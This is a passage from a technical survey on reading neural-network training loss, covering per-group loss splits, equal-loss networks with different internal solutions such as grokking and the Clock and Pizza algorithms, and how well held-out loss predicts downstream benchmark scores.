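Cancellation can also mislead anyone who sorts tokens by their loss. The tokens with the highest loss at one checkpoint include many whose loss is only temporarily high, so the group's average loss will tend to fall by the next checkpoint even if the network has learned nothing. It's safer to group tokens by something that doesn't depend on the run.

The easiest way to split the loss is by the source of the text. Separate curves for code, scientific papers and conversation can show that a new data mix lowered the loss on one source and raised it on another. These groups are large, so their average losses are precise, but they can still hide changes in a rare skill, just as the total loss does.

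Grouping tokens by their frequency in the training data helps separate the early learning of word frequencies from later progress, and can reveal when a model improves only on common words. In the Pythia models, losses near zero were the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss. A change in the average may therefore come mainly from these high-loss tokens.

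Splitting the loss by token position is useful whenever two runs provide different amounts of context. Mircea and colleagues trained the same model on sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and the longer sequences gave a lower training loss after the break. The advantage disappeared when they tested both models on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so training on longer sequences had not made the model better when given the same amount of context. Plotting the loss for the first 1,024 positions separately would also have shown this.

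Testing for a known skill is the clearest way to find out whether a network has learned it, as with the repeated random tokens used to test for induction heads. But someone has to think of the skill first, which methods such as POLCA are meant to make unnecessary.

Splitting the loss means checking many groups, and with enough groups some will appear to have changed by chance. If nothing has changed in any of 400 independent groups, about 20 will still show a significant change at the 5% level, and the largest deviation will be around three standard deviations. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold has to be about 3.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation between seeds has to be estimated separately for each group, because the loss on a group of 4,000 tokens can vary much more between seeds than the average over 4 million.

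When no formula can estimate how often a search would find a pattern by chance, one can repeat the search on data from which any real pattern has been removed. Lan and colleagues tried this after noticing that the layers of a small network often made their biggest gains at the same step. They shifted each layer's record at random by up to two steps and counted these coincidences again. The original records had an average of 9.4, compared with 0.4 in the shifted records.

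It also helps to find the groups on one half of the held-out text and measure them on the other half. This guards against patterns that arise by chance in the text, but not against those that arise by chance in the training run, because the losses on both halves come from the same network. A second run with a new seed can check for the latter, provided the groups are fixed before it starts.

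## When equal losses hide different internal solutions

Two networks can have the same loss on every measured group of tokens and still have different internal solutions, because the loss depends only on a network's outputs, however finely one splits it. A network's internal solution is the features and computation it uses to produce those outputs.

### Three ways to share a loss value

Some differences between networks are mere bookkeeping. Take a network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units that computes

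$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

This equals $x$ for every input. Swapping the two units, together with their weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function. So does doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways, all of which give exactly the same loss on any data.

The same outputs can also come from different representations, which are the patterns of activity in a network's hidden layers. Suppose the task is to output the first of two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Network A has the hidden values $(x_1, 0)$ and network B has $(x_1, 10x_2)$. Both output their first hidden value, so they agree on every input. But the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden values in A and hidden values 10 apart in B. Reordering or rescaling units cannot turn one network into the other.

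Two networks can have equal average losses and different outputs. For example, suppose both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and always give their chosen answer a probability of 0.9. One gets questions 1 to 10 wrong, and the other gets questions 11 to 20 wrong. Each has an accuracy of 90% and a loss of 0.325, yet they disagree on 20 questions. Comparing their outputs on each question reveals this with very little computation, so it makes sense to do that before looking inside the networks.

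### How far representation and function can come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network's representations have when its loss is already as low as possible. They studied networks with two layers and no ReLU or similar function between them, which compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and have the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

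$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The output stays the same, but the hidden representation changes from $h$ to $Qh$. This accounts for much of the freedom in choosing the weights, and the rest comes from parts of the input or the hidden layer that the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every set of weights with the minimum loss. To show how little minimum loss constrains the hidden representations, they took a network that linked items to their places in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solved the task perfectly, but for which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

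They repeated the demonstration with a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, this time arranging the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a drawing of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the network's confidence, and therefore its loss, may have changed. In a stricter version, they used only changes that preserve every output exactly, such as adding units that feed into nothing. These changes also produced a pattern of similarities between images that had little to do with the task.

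One might expect good performance on new data to rule out such odd solutions. In the two-layer linear networks it doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. A network with one weight per layer shows why. It computes $w_2 w_1 x$, and the task requires $w_1 w_2 = 1$. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs both weights, the expected squared error at $x = 1$ is

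$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4$$

With both weights at 1, the bracket equals 2. With weights of 10 and 0.1, it is about 100, so the same small noise raises the loss about 50 times as much, although both networks have zero loss without noise. In larger linear networks, the solutions that withstand weight noise best all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data alone determines.

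These results show which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. Weight decay favours small weights, so ordinary training probably reaches a much narrower range of solutions than the elephant examples suggest.

Language models have a further constraint on their last layer because they score each token by taking the dot product of the text's final hidden representation and a vector for that token. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem about such models. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then one model's final representation is a linear transformation of the other's.

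The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Suppose two models give the right answer a probability of 0.999. One splits the remainder into 0.0009 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "dog", and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is 0.0018 nats, but each gives one of the wrong answers nine times the probability that the other model gives it. The representation has to encode such ratios, but they barely affect the loss. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the models became more confident. The similarity of their representations, on a scale where 1 means that one is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

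They also trained image classifiers whose last representation had only two dimensions. Two of these had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a similarity of 0.55. Images of trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. But the models' predictions also differed a great deal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats between them. The pair is therefore an example of nearly equal loss with different outputs, and it doesn't show that trained models with nearly equal outputs differ inside.

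### What repeated training finds

These differences matter for reading training logs because they also arise in ordinary image classifiers, not only in constructed examples. In *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, Im, Tao and Branson (2016) trained the same network with several optimisers, starting from the same initial weights and using the same batches. The trained networks all had an error of about 11% on held-out images, but any two of them disagreed on about 8% of the labels.

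Reordered copies of one network would never disagree, so these two networks computed different functions. But their errors were related. If the errors had been independent, the networks would have disagreed on about 20% of the images. They disagreed on 8%, so at least 7 of the 11 percentage points of error came from images that both networks got wrong.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared the hidden layers of 200 networks of one design, trained on the same images with different initial weights and learning rates. All reached a similar training loss, but their representations in the eighth layer formed five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rate. Grouping the networks by how well they still performed after the researchers deleted some of their units produced almost the same clusters, so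 the similarity measure is unlikely to have created them. Many of the networks also had similar test accuracy, so comparing only loss and accuracy would have missed much of this difference. It remained unclear what distinguished the clusters beyond the learning rate.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out examples from the same dataset, MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

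McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Guessing would score 50%, and always using the shortcut would score 0%.

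MNLI couldn't reveal this because the shortcut seldom gives a wrong answer there. Scores on its 9,815 held-out examples spanned only 1.2 points, or about 118 examples. The experiment compared models with similar accuracy rather than similar loss, but an average loss over the same examples would give the rare swaps just as little weight.

The runs also appear to lie in different regions of weight space. Two networks are mode-connected if a path of low loss joins their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 BERT runs by mode connectivity. The groups essentially matched the split between runs that relied on the shortcut and runs that made some use of grammar.

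### Grokking: a solution that forms behind a flat loss

Researchers inferred BERT's strategies from its behaviour, but in much smaller networks they have worked out the computation itself. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, and its training loss fell close to zero, but it did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking. It didn't happen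 without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, by storing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.
2. It multiplies these values for the two inputs $a$ and $b$ and combines the products to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. This works because $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ for any two angles, and a similar rule holds for the sine.
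3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five values of $k$, called key frequencies. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 gets only 1.4.

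Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing the key frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of cosines at the five key frequencies reduced the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

Once the mechanism is known, two losses computed at each checkpoint can show when it formed. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. A memorised table of answers is spread over many frequencies, so if the network relies on one, removing the five key frequencies barely raises its loss. If excluded loss on the training pairs rises while ordinary training loss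 stays low, the network has switched from memorised answers to rotation for pairs it already got right.

A set of course slides on this work, also called *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), summarises how the curves move in the three phases that Nanda and colleagues identified:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
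| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Held-out loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |

The network built most of the general method during circuit formation, but neither of the usual curves showed this at the time. Held-out loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method on new pairs.

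These measures depend on knowing the mechanism, and here the key frequencies came from the finished network. The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure, how few frequencies dominate, tracks grokking well for modular addition, but that multiplication needs a different one, based on the balance of sines and cosines.

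### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that the networks learned at least two different methods. The researchers call the method above the Clock. It depends on multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When they held attention constant, so that the network weighted both inputs equally regardless of their values, it learned a method they call the Pizza.

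The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the average of the two points. With angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the average lies in the direction $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ or directly opposite, at a distance of $|\cos((\alpha-\beta)/2)|$ from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the average falls in. This takes an operation like absolute value, which ReLU units compute easily. The score for answer $c$ is

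$$\left|\cos\left(w_k(a-b)/2\right)\right| \cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness because it approaches zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

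Two of Zhong and colleagues' measurements distinguish the methods. Gradient symmetricity measures whether changing the first number's representation affects the score in the same way as changing the second's. The Pizza should score close to 100%, because averaging treats both numbers alike. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, because the network multiplies them. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference explains most of the variation, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

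| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also varied the width of the network and the strength of attention, and found sharp transitions between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

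This difference partly shows up in the loss. The Pizza lowers all the scores for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, which makes the network less confident about them. Someone could look for a Pizza by grouping the held-out loss by $a-b$, but they would have no reason to choose those groups unless they already suspected one.

### A strategy that comes and goes

A network can also change its strategy during training while the loss steadily improves. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) describes a network trained to label an image after seeing a few labelled examples. The network could copy the label of a matching example, which is in-context learning, or remember from training which label belongs to which kind of image. Both strategies gave the right answer on the training data. To tell them apart, the researchers tested the network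 on sequences with reassigned labels, where only the examples in the context could help. In-context learning appeared first and later faded, while the training loss kept falling.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy that used both the context and remembered labels. The two strategies competed but also shared parts of the network, so learning one helped the network learn the other. Someone who needs a network to use new labels might therefore do better with an earlier checkpoint, even though its loss is higher. The networks were small and trained on artificial data, so the result doesn't establish that large language models lose this ability.

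### Tests for internal differences

Most comparisons of hidden layers start from a similarity score. Canonical correlation analysis, which Morcos and colleagues used, finds weighted sums of one network's units that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. The result doesn't depend on the order or scale of the units, which makes it suitable for comparing internal solutions. But a simple average of the correlations gives unimportant patterns as much weight as important ones. Morcos and colleagues found that many of these unimportant patterns were still changing after performance had leveled off, so they weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounted for.

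A popular alternative is to predict one network's hidden activity from the other's by linear regression. In the example with hidden values $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, 10x_2)$, network B's values predict A's perfectly, but A's can't predict B's second value if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated. The networks compute the same function, so the low score in that direction reflects only information that B's output doesn't use. Braun and colleagues found this more generally in linear networks, where the score depended more on how much unneeded information the representations contained than on whether the networks computed the same function.

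Interpolation compares the weights instead, by measuring the loss along a straight line between two networks. Wen and colleagues did this between checkpoints of one run. Im and colleagues found a region of high loss between the networks trained by every pair of optimisers. High loss along the line doesn't alone show that the networks differ, as the two-unit network from the start of this section illustrates. One unit has weights of 1 in and 1 out, and the other has −1 in and −1 out. Swapping the units gives an identical function, but halfway between the two versions every weight is zero, and so is every output. Researchers should therefore match up the units before interpolating. Even then, a curved path may have low loss when the straight one doesn't.

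The local learning coefficient describes the surroundings of a single checkpoint. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a single weight $x$ with a loss of $x^2$, the allowed range at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ is 0.02 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $x^4$, it is 0.2 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Both minima have a loss of zero, but the second requires less precise weights. In a real network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by letting the weights wander near the checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises.

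A change in the coefficient while the loss is flat suggests that something inside the network has changed, but it doesn't show what. Networks with equal coefficients can also have different solutions. The one-weight-per-layer networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have $\lambda = 1/2$, although weight noise does 50 times as much damage to the second.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's hidden activity, to test whether the network contains it. A probe could read $x_2$ from network B without error, even though B's output never depends on $x_2$. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Setting B's second hidden value to zero changes no outputs, whereas setting the first to zero changes almost all of them.

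Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had six clearly visible circles in its representation of the numbers. Accuracy stayed above 90% with only the three main circles, but was 16.7% with only the other three. A probe would have found all six, even though three of them did little for accuracy on their own. Interventions can mislead too, because a network may have a backup that takes over when one part is missing. Removing two parts together therefore sometimes has an effect that removing each one separately doesn't.

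### The case for convergence

Trained networks often resemble each other, even though solutions with equal loss can differ in many ways. Morcos and colleagues found that wide networks had representations more similar to each other than narrow networks did, and that more accurate groups of networks were also more alike. The correlation between test accuracy and the distance between representations was −0.96. They also trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on randomly labelled ones, and all of them reached a training loss near zero. In the later layers, the networks that had learned the real labels resembled each other, while those that had memorised random labels differed as much from each other as from the first group.

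Nielsen and colleagues saw the same effect of width in small networks on artificial data. If the effect holds at larger scales, some of the variety in the experiments above comes from using small networks.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that different networks approach one common representation as they improve. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that this happens exactly in one mathematical model, a linear network embedded in a larger one. Most of the model's lowest-loss solutions do not have matching representations, but the randomness of training drives it to those that do. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' elephant example, because a vast range of solutions can exist even if training reaches only a few. The proof relies on the model being linear, so it is uncertain how much it applies to practical networks.

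Modular addition also offers some support for convergence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found that networks whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn similar methods based on sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that even the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of units responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and combining several groups leaves only one possible answer. This is the principle of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8.

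Whether two networks have "the same" solution depends on the level of description. The Clock and the Pizza may share a plan, but different numbers are hard for each, so predicting their errors requires the more detailed description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reached a mixed conclusion for a wider class of mathematical operations. Its networks all used methods from one family, but which methods a network learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

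Language models trained with different seeds seem to share few individual units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five such GPT-2 models and found that only 1% to 5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs across models. Matching single units is a strict test, because a feature spread over many units could be present in all five models without any single unit matching.

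*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw nearly identical pictures. One network in each pair came from many rounds in which people on a website picked images they liked and bred new ones from them. The other was trained in the usual way to reproduce the final image. Changing a single weight in the bred networks tended to alter the picture in meaningful ways, while in the trained networks the same part of the picture depended on scattered, tangled pieces of the network. The paper's fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that large models may have the same problem, and that it may limit how well they generalise and learn new things. This is still a conjecture, because training a network on one picture does little to encourage reusable parts.

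The training recipe also affects how much influence the initial weights have on the trained network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, training accuracy was always above 99.5%, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% with the smallest initial weights to 59% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged. The spread shrank to 4.3 points with the Adam optimiser and vanished with a well-tuned standard recipe. Measuring only training accuracy would have missed these differences, which were visible in test accuracy.

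### When the difference matters

If a network will be used unchanged, only its outputs matter. The order and scale of its units make no difference, and neither do unused features such as $x_2$ in network B. These differences can matter once someone modifies the network. If a new task requires $x_2$, B needs one new output weight, while A has to relearn a feature that it discards. Rounding the weights to save memory acts like weight noise, so it can harm one of two networks with equal losses much more than the other. Averaging the weights of two runs can produce a network that performs far worse than either if their units are in different orders. A probe fitted to one run may also fail on another, even if their outputs are identical. Braun and colleagues found that a linear readout trained on one hidden representation quickly stopped working as the weights moved among solutions with the same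 function.

If the outputs differ, the difference matters only if the network will receive inputs on which the candidate solutions disagree. Those inputs are usually rare in the held-out set, so someone has to write them on purpose, as McCoy and colleagues did. Even 200 swapped sentences are enough to distinguish a BERT run that scores 0% from one that scores 66%, because the margin of error on a run's accuracy is at most about 7 points.

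## What the final loss predicts about other tasks

McCoy and colleagues could write sentences to expose BERT's shortcut because they knew which weakness to look for. A general language model has too many uses for anyone to write such tests for all of them. Teams therefore often choose between networks by their final held-out loss, assuming that a lower loss means better downstream performance (performance on tasks other than the one the network was trained on). That often works, but several studies have found conditions in which it doesn't.

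### The case for loss

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies how to use remaining computing power when new text runs out. The researchers trained networks with 14 million to 600 million weights. They either repeated the available text for up to 64 passes or had a small language model rewrite each document in up to 16 versions, for example as a list of questions and answers. They plotted each network's benchmark scores against its held-out loss in bits per byte. On each task, all the runs fell on a single curve, so networks with the same loss scored about equally well, regardless of their size or whether the text was repeated or rewritten.

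Five of the benchmarks measured accuracy, mostly on reading comprehension and common sense. Small networks score close to chance on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, so Qin and colleagues instead measured the bits per byte of the correct answer. Those curves are weaker evidence because they compare one loss with another. All the networks shared one design and one source of text, and the team picked learning rates and weight decays by held-out loss, so the result doesn't show what happens when two networks reach the same loss with very different settings.

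The curve from loss to score is usually S-shaped. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, describe it with a sigmoid:

$$f(L) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1 + e^{\alpha(L - \beta)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the score from guessing, $\beta$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. Researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to models whose losses and scores are already known. The table shows an invented test with $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = 2$ and four options per question, so $\gamma$ is 0.25.

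| Fall in loss | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| 3.00 to 2.90 | 25.2% to 25.3% |
| 2.05 to 1.95 | 56.9% to 68.1% |
| 1.10 to 1.00 | 99.7% to 99.8% |

The same improvement in loss raises the benchmark score by 11 points in the middle of the curve and by almost nothing at either end. A score can therefore stay at chance for most of a run while the loss falls steadily, and then climb quickly. Even in the middle, a 0.01 difference in loss changes the score by only about 1.1 points, which few benchmarks can detect.

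O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) also found loss to be a useful guide to fine-tuning settings in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have 8 billion weights, on four business tasks such as customer support, varying the learning rate and batch size. They used both full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. GPT-5.5 then graded each model's answers to 200 held-out prompts.

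For each model and method, they calculated the rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 if every run with a lower loss scored higher and 0 if there is no relation. The correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. When they looked at each task separately, 14 of the 16 correlations were negative. The two exceptions were close to zero, and each came from eight runs with similar losses.

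These scores aren't fully independent of the loss. The training examples were answers that had already passed the same evaluation, so a model that predicts them well should also score well. The relation did not always hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but scored worse. The two families split text into tokens differently, which may explain part of the mismatch.

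### Flatness as a tie-breaker

When two networks have the same loss, a second measurement, such as flatness, might show which is better. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues (2022) produced language models with equal pretraining loss but different downstream accuracy by continuing training, using a larger network or changing the training algorithm. They attributed the better results to flatter solutions.

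O'Neill and colleagues tested this idea on their fine-tuned models. They estimated flatness with the trace of the Fisher information,

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(\hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a token drawn from the network's own predictions. In a network that fits its data well, this equals the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights, so a small value means a flat solution.

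Among the nine models that had not yet been fine-tuned, the correlation between flatness and score mostly reflected model size. The rank correlation was −0.90, compared with −0.35 for loss, but larger models had both flatter solutions and higher scores. After the team accounted for size, the correlation for flatness fell to −0.15. Among the fine-tuned models, where size was fixed, flatness predicted scores less well than loss in every group, and in one group the flatter models scored lower.

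The team also compared pairs of models whose losses were within 0.01 of each other. The flatter model scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The 77% was 17 out of 22 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. But some of those pairs must share a model, so they aren't all independent: 22 separate pairs would require 44 models, and the group had only 32.

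Flatness was more closely related than loss to what the models kept from before fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as a word limit, the flatness measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the score across eight models, compared with −0.36 for loss. However, the eight models were four pairs, each with one trained with AdamW and one with Muon. The Muon model was flatter and scored higher in every pair, so something else about Muon could be responsible for the higher scores.

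### The wrong held-out text

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, Yandex, 2026) describes how the loss on documents held out from the training corpus misled the team. Their model has 80 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. To choose its learning rate and batch size, they trained models with about 5 and 10 billion weights, looked for the settings that gave the lowest held-out loss, and extrapolated those settings to the full size.

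They then checked the prediction with runs of 2 trillion tokens. If the predicted batch size was about right, halving it and adjusting the learning rate should not have helped. But the run with the smaller batch did significantly better on 10 of 59 benchmarks and significantly worse on only one. With a 5% threshold, about three benchmarks would show significant differences by chance. The average score was only 0.46 points higher, however, and with just two runs, the difference could be due to a lucky seed.

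In a more direct test, the team ranked models by average benchmark score and checked how well that ranking agreed with the models' ranking by loss on several kinds of text.

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is below the 50% expected by chance. The high figures are partly due to selection, because the team chose the code sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. The choice of text still had a large practical effect. Averaging the predictions from several of the best sets raised the recommended learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082.

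A likely reason is that the tokens that matter for a benchmark, like the closing brackets in the earlier example, make up too little of an ordinary corpus to affect the average loss much.

Measuring loss on held-out training text causes another problem when the training data changes during a run. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 1 trillion tokens of one mix, then on 1 trillion tokens of a mix with more synthetic text. The held-out loss jumped to a different level at the switch, so the same loss corresponded to different benchmark scores before and after.

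Their solution, SuperValid, builds new held-out text for each broad ability, such as mathematics or coding:

1. A language model extracts the concepts and reasoning patterns that the benchmark questions for that ability depend on.
2. A search program finds web text about each of them.
3. A second model discards passages that aren't relevant.
4. The first model rewrites the remaining passages as explanations and problems in varied settings.

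The loss on this text kept nearly the same relation to benchmark scores when the training mix changed. To see whether all the steps were necessary, Sun and colleagues tried simpler versions of the method on a set of published models and measured how far the fitted sigmoid was from the models' general-knowledge scores. The typical error was 8.5 points using the benchmark questions with their answers filled in, 4.8 using the retrieved web text without rewriting, and 2.6 using the full method.

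An error of 2.6 points is small enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but too large to rank models with similar scores. SuperValid also starts from the benchmarks whose scores it then predicts, so it may miss abilities that those benchmarks don't test. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that they compared per-token losses between models with different tokenisers.

### Optimisers that change the result without changing the loss

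A training corpus combines many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and each source has its own best weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, argue that it matters how far apart these best weights are. In a simplified model where every source's loss is a bowl of the same curvature $a$, the expected loss on a new task from the same distribution is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a\sigma^2}{K}$$

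$K$ is the number of sources and $\sigma^2$ measures how widely their best weights are scattered. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore perform differently on a new task if one lies where the sources' best weights are closer together. The formula also suggests that this closeness matters less with more sources.

Ordinary training computes the gradients of several small batches at the same weights and adds them. Nexus instead takes a tiny step on a copy of the network after each batch, so it computes each gradient at the weights the previous step produced. It then passes the total movement to a standard optimiser such as AdamW. To a close approximation, this adds a push towards weights where the gradients of different batches point the same way. It needs almost no extra computation.

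Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights both ways on the same data.

| | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a separate text collection | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
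| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The difference in pretraining loss is within the noise floor measured by Kim and colleagues, but the GSM8K scores differ by 15 points. In a model with 1 billion weights, the two losses were identical and the GSM8K score rose by only 2 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A new seed alone can also change a score by more than 7 points, as happened with the fine-tuned Greek models.

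Loss on the benchmarks' correct answers is better evidence than accuracy because it varies more smoothly. It was lower with Nexus on all eight benchmarks at both model sizes, even on GPQA, where the larger model's accuracy fell. A team that measured loss on a wider range of text would therefore have seen at least part of the improvement.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

A network's score right after pretraining may not matter much if it will be fine-tuned. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on the same tasks. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest held-out loss with the one that gave the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

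| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best by pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

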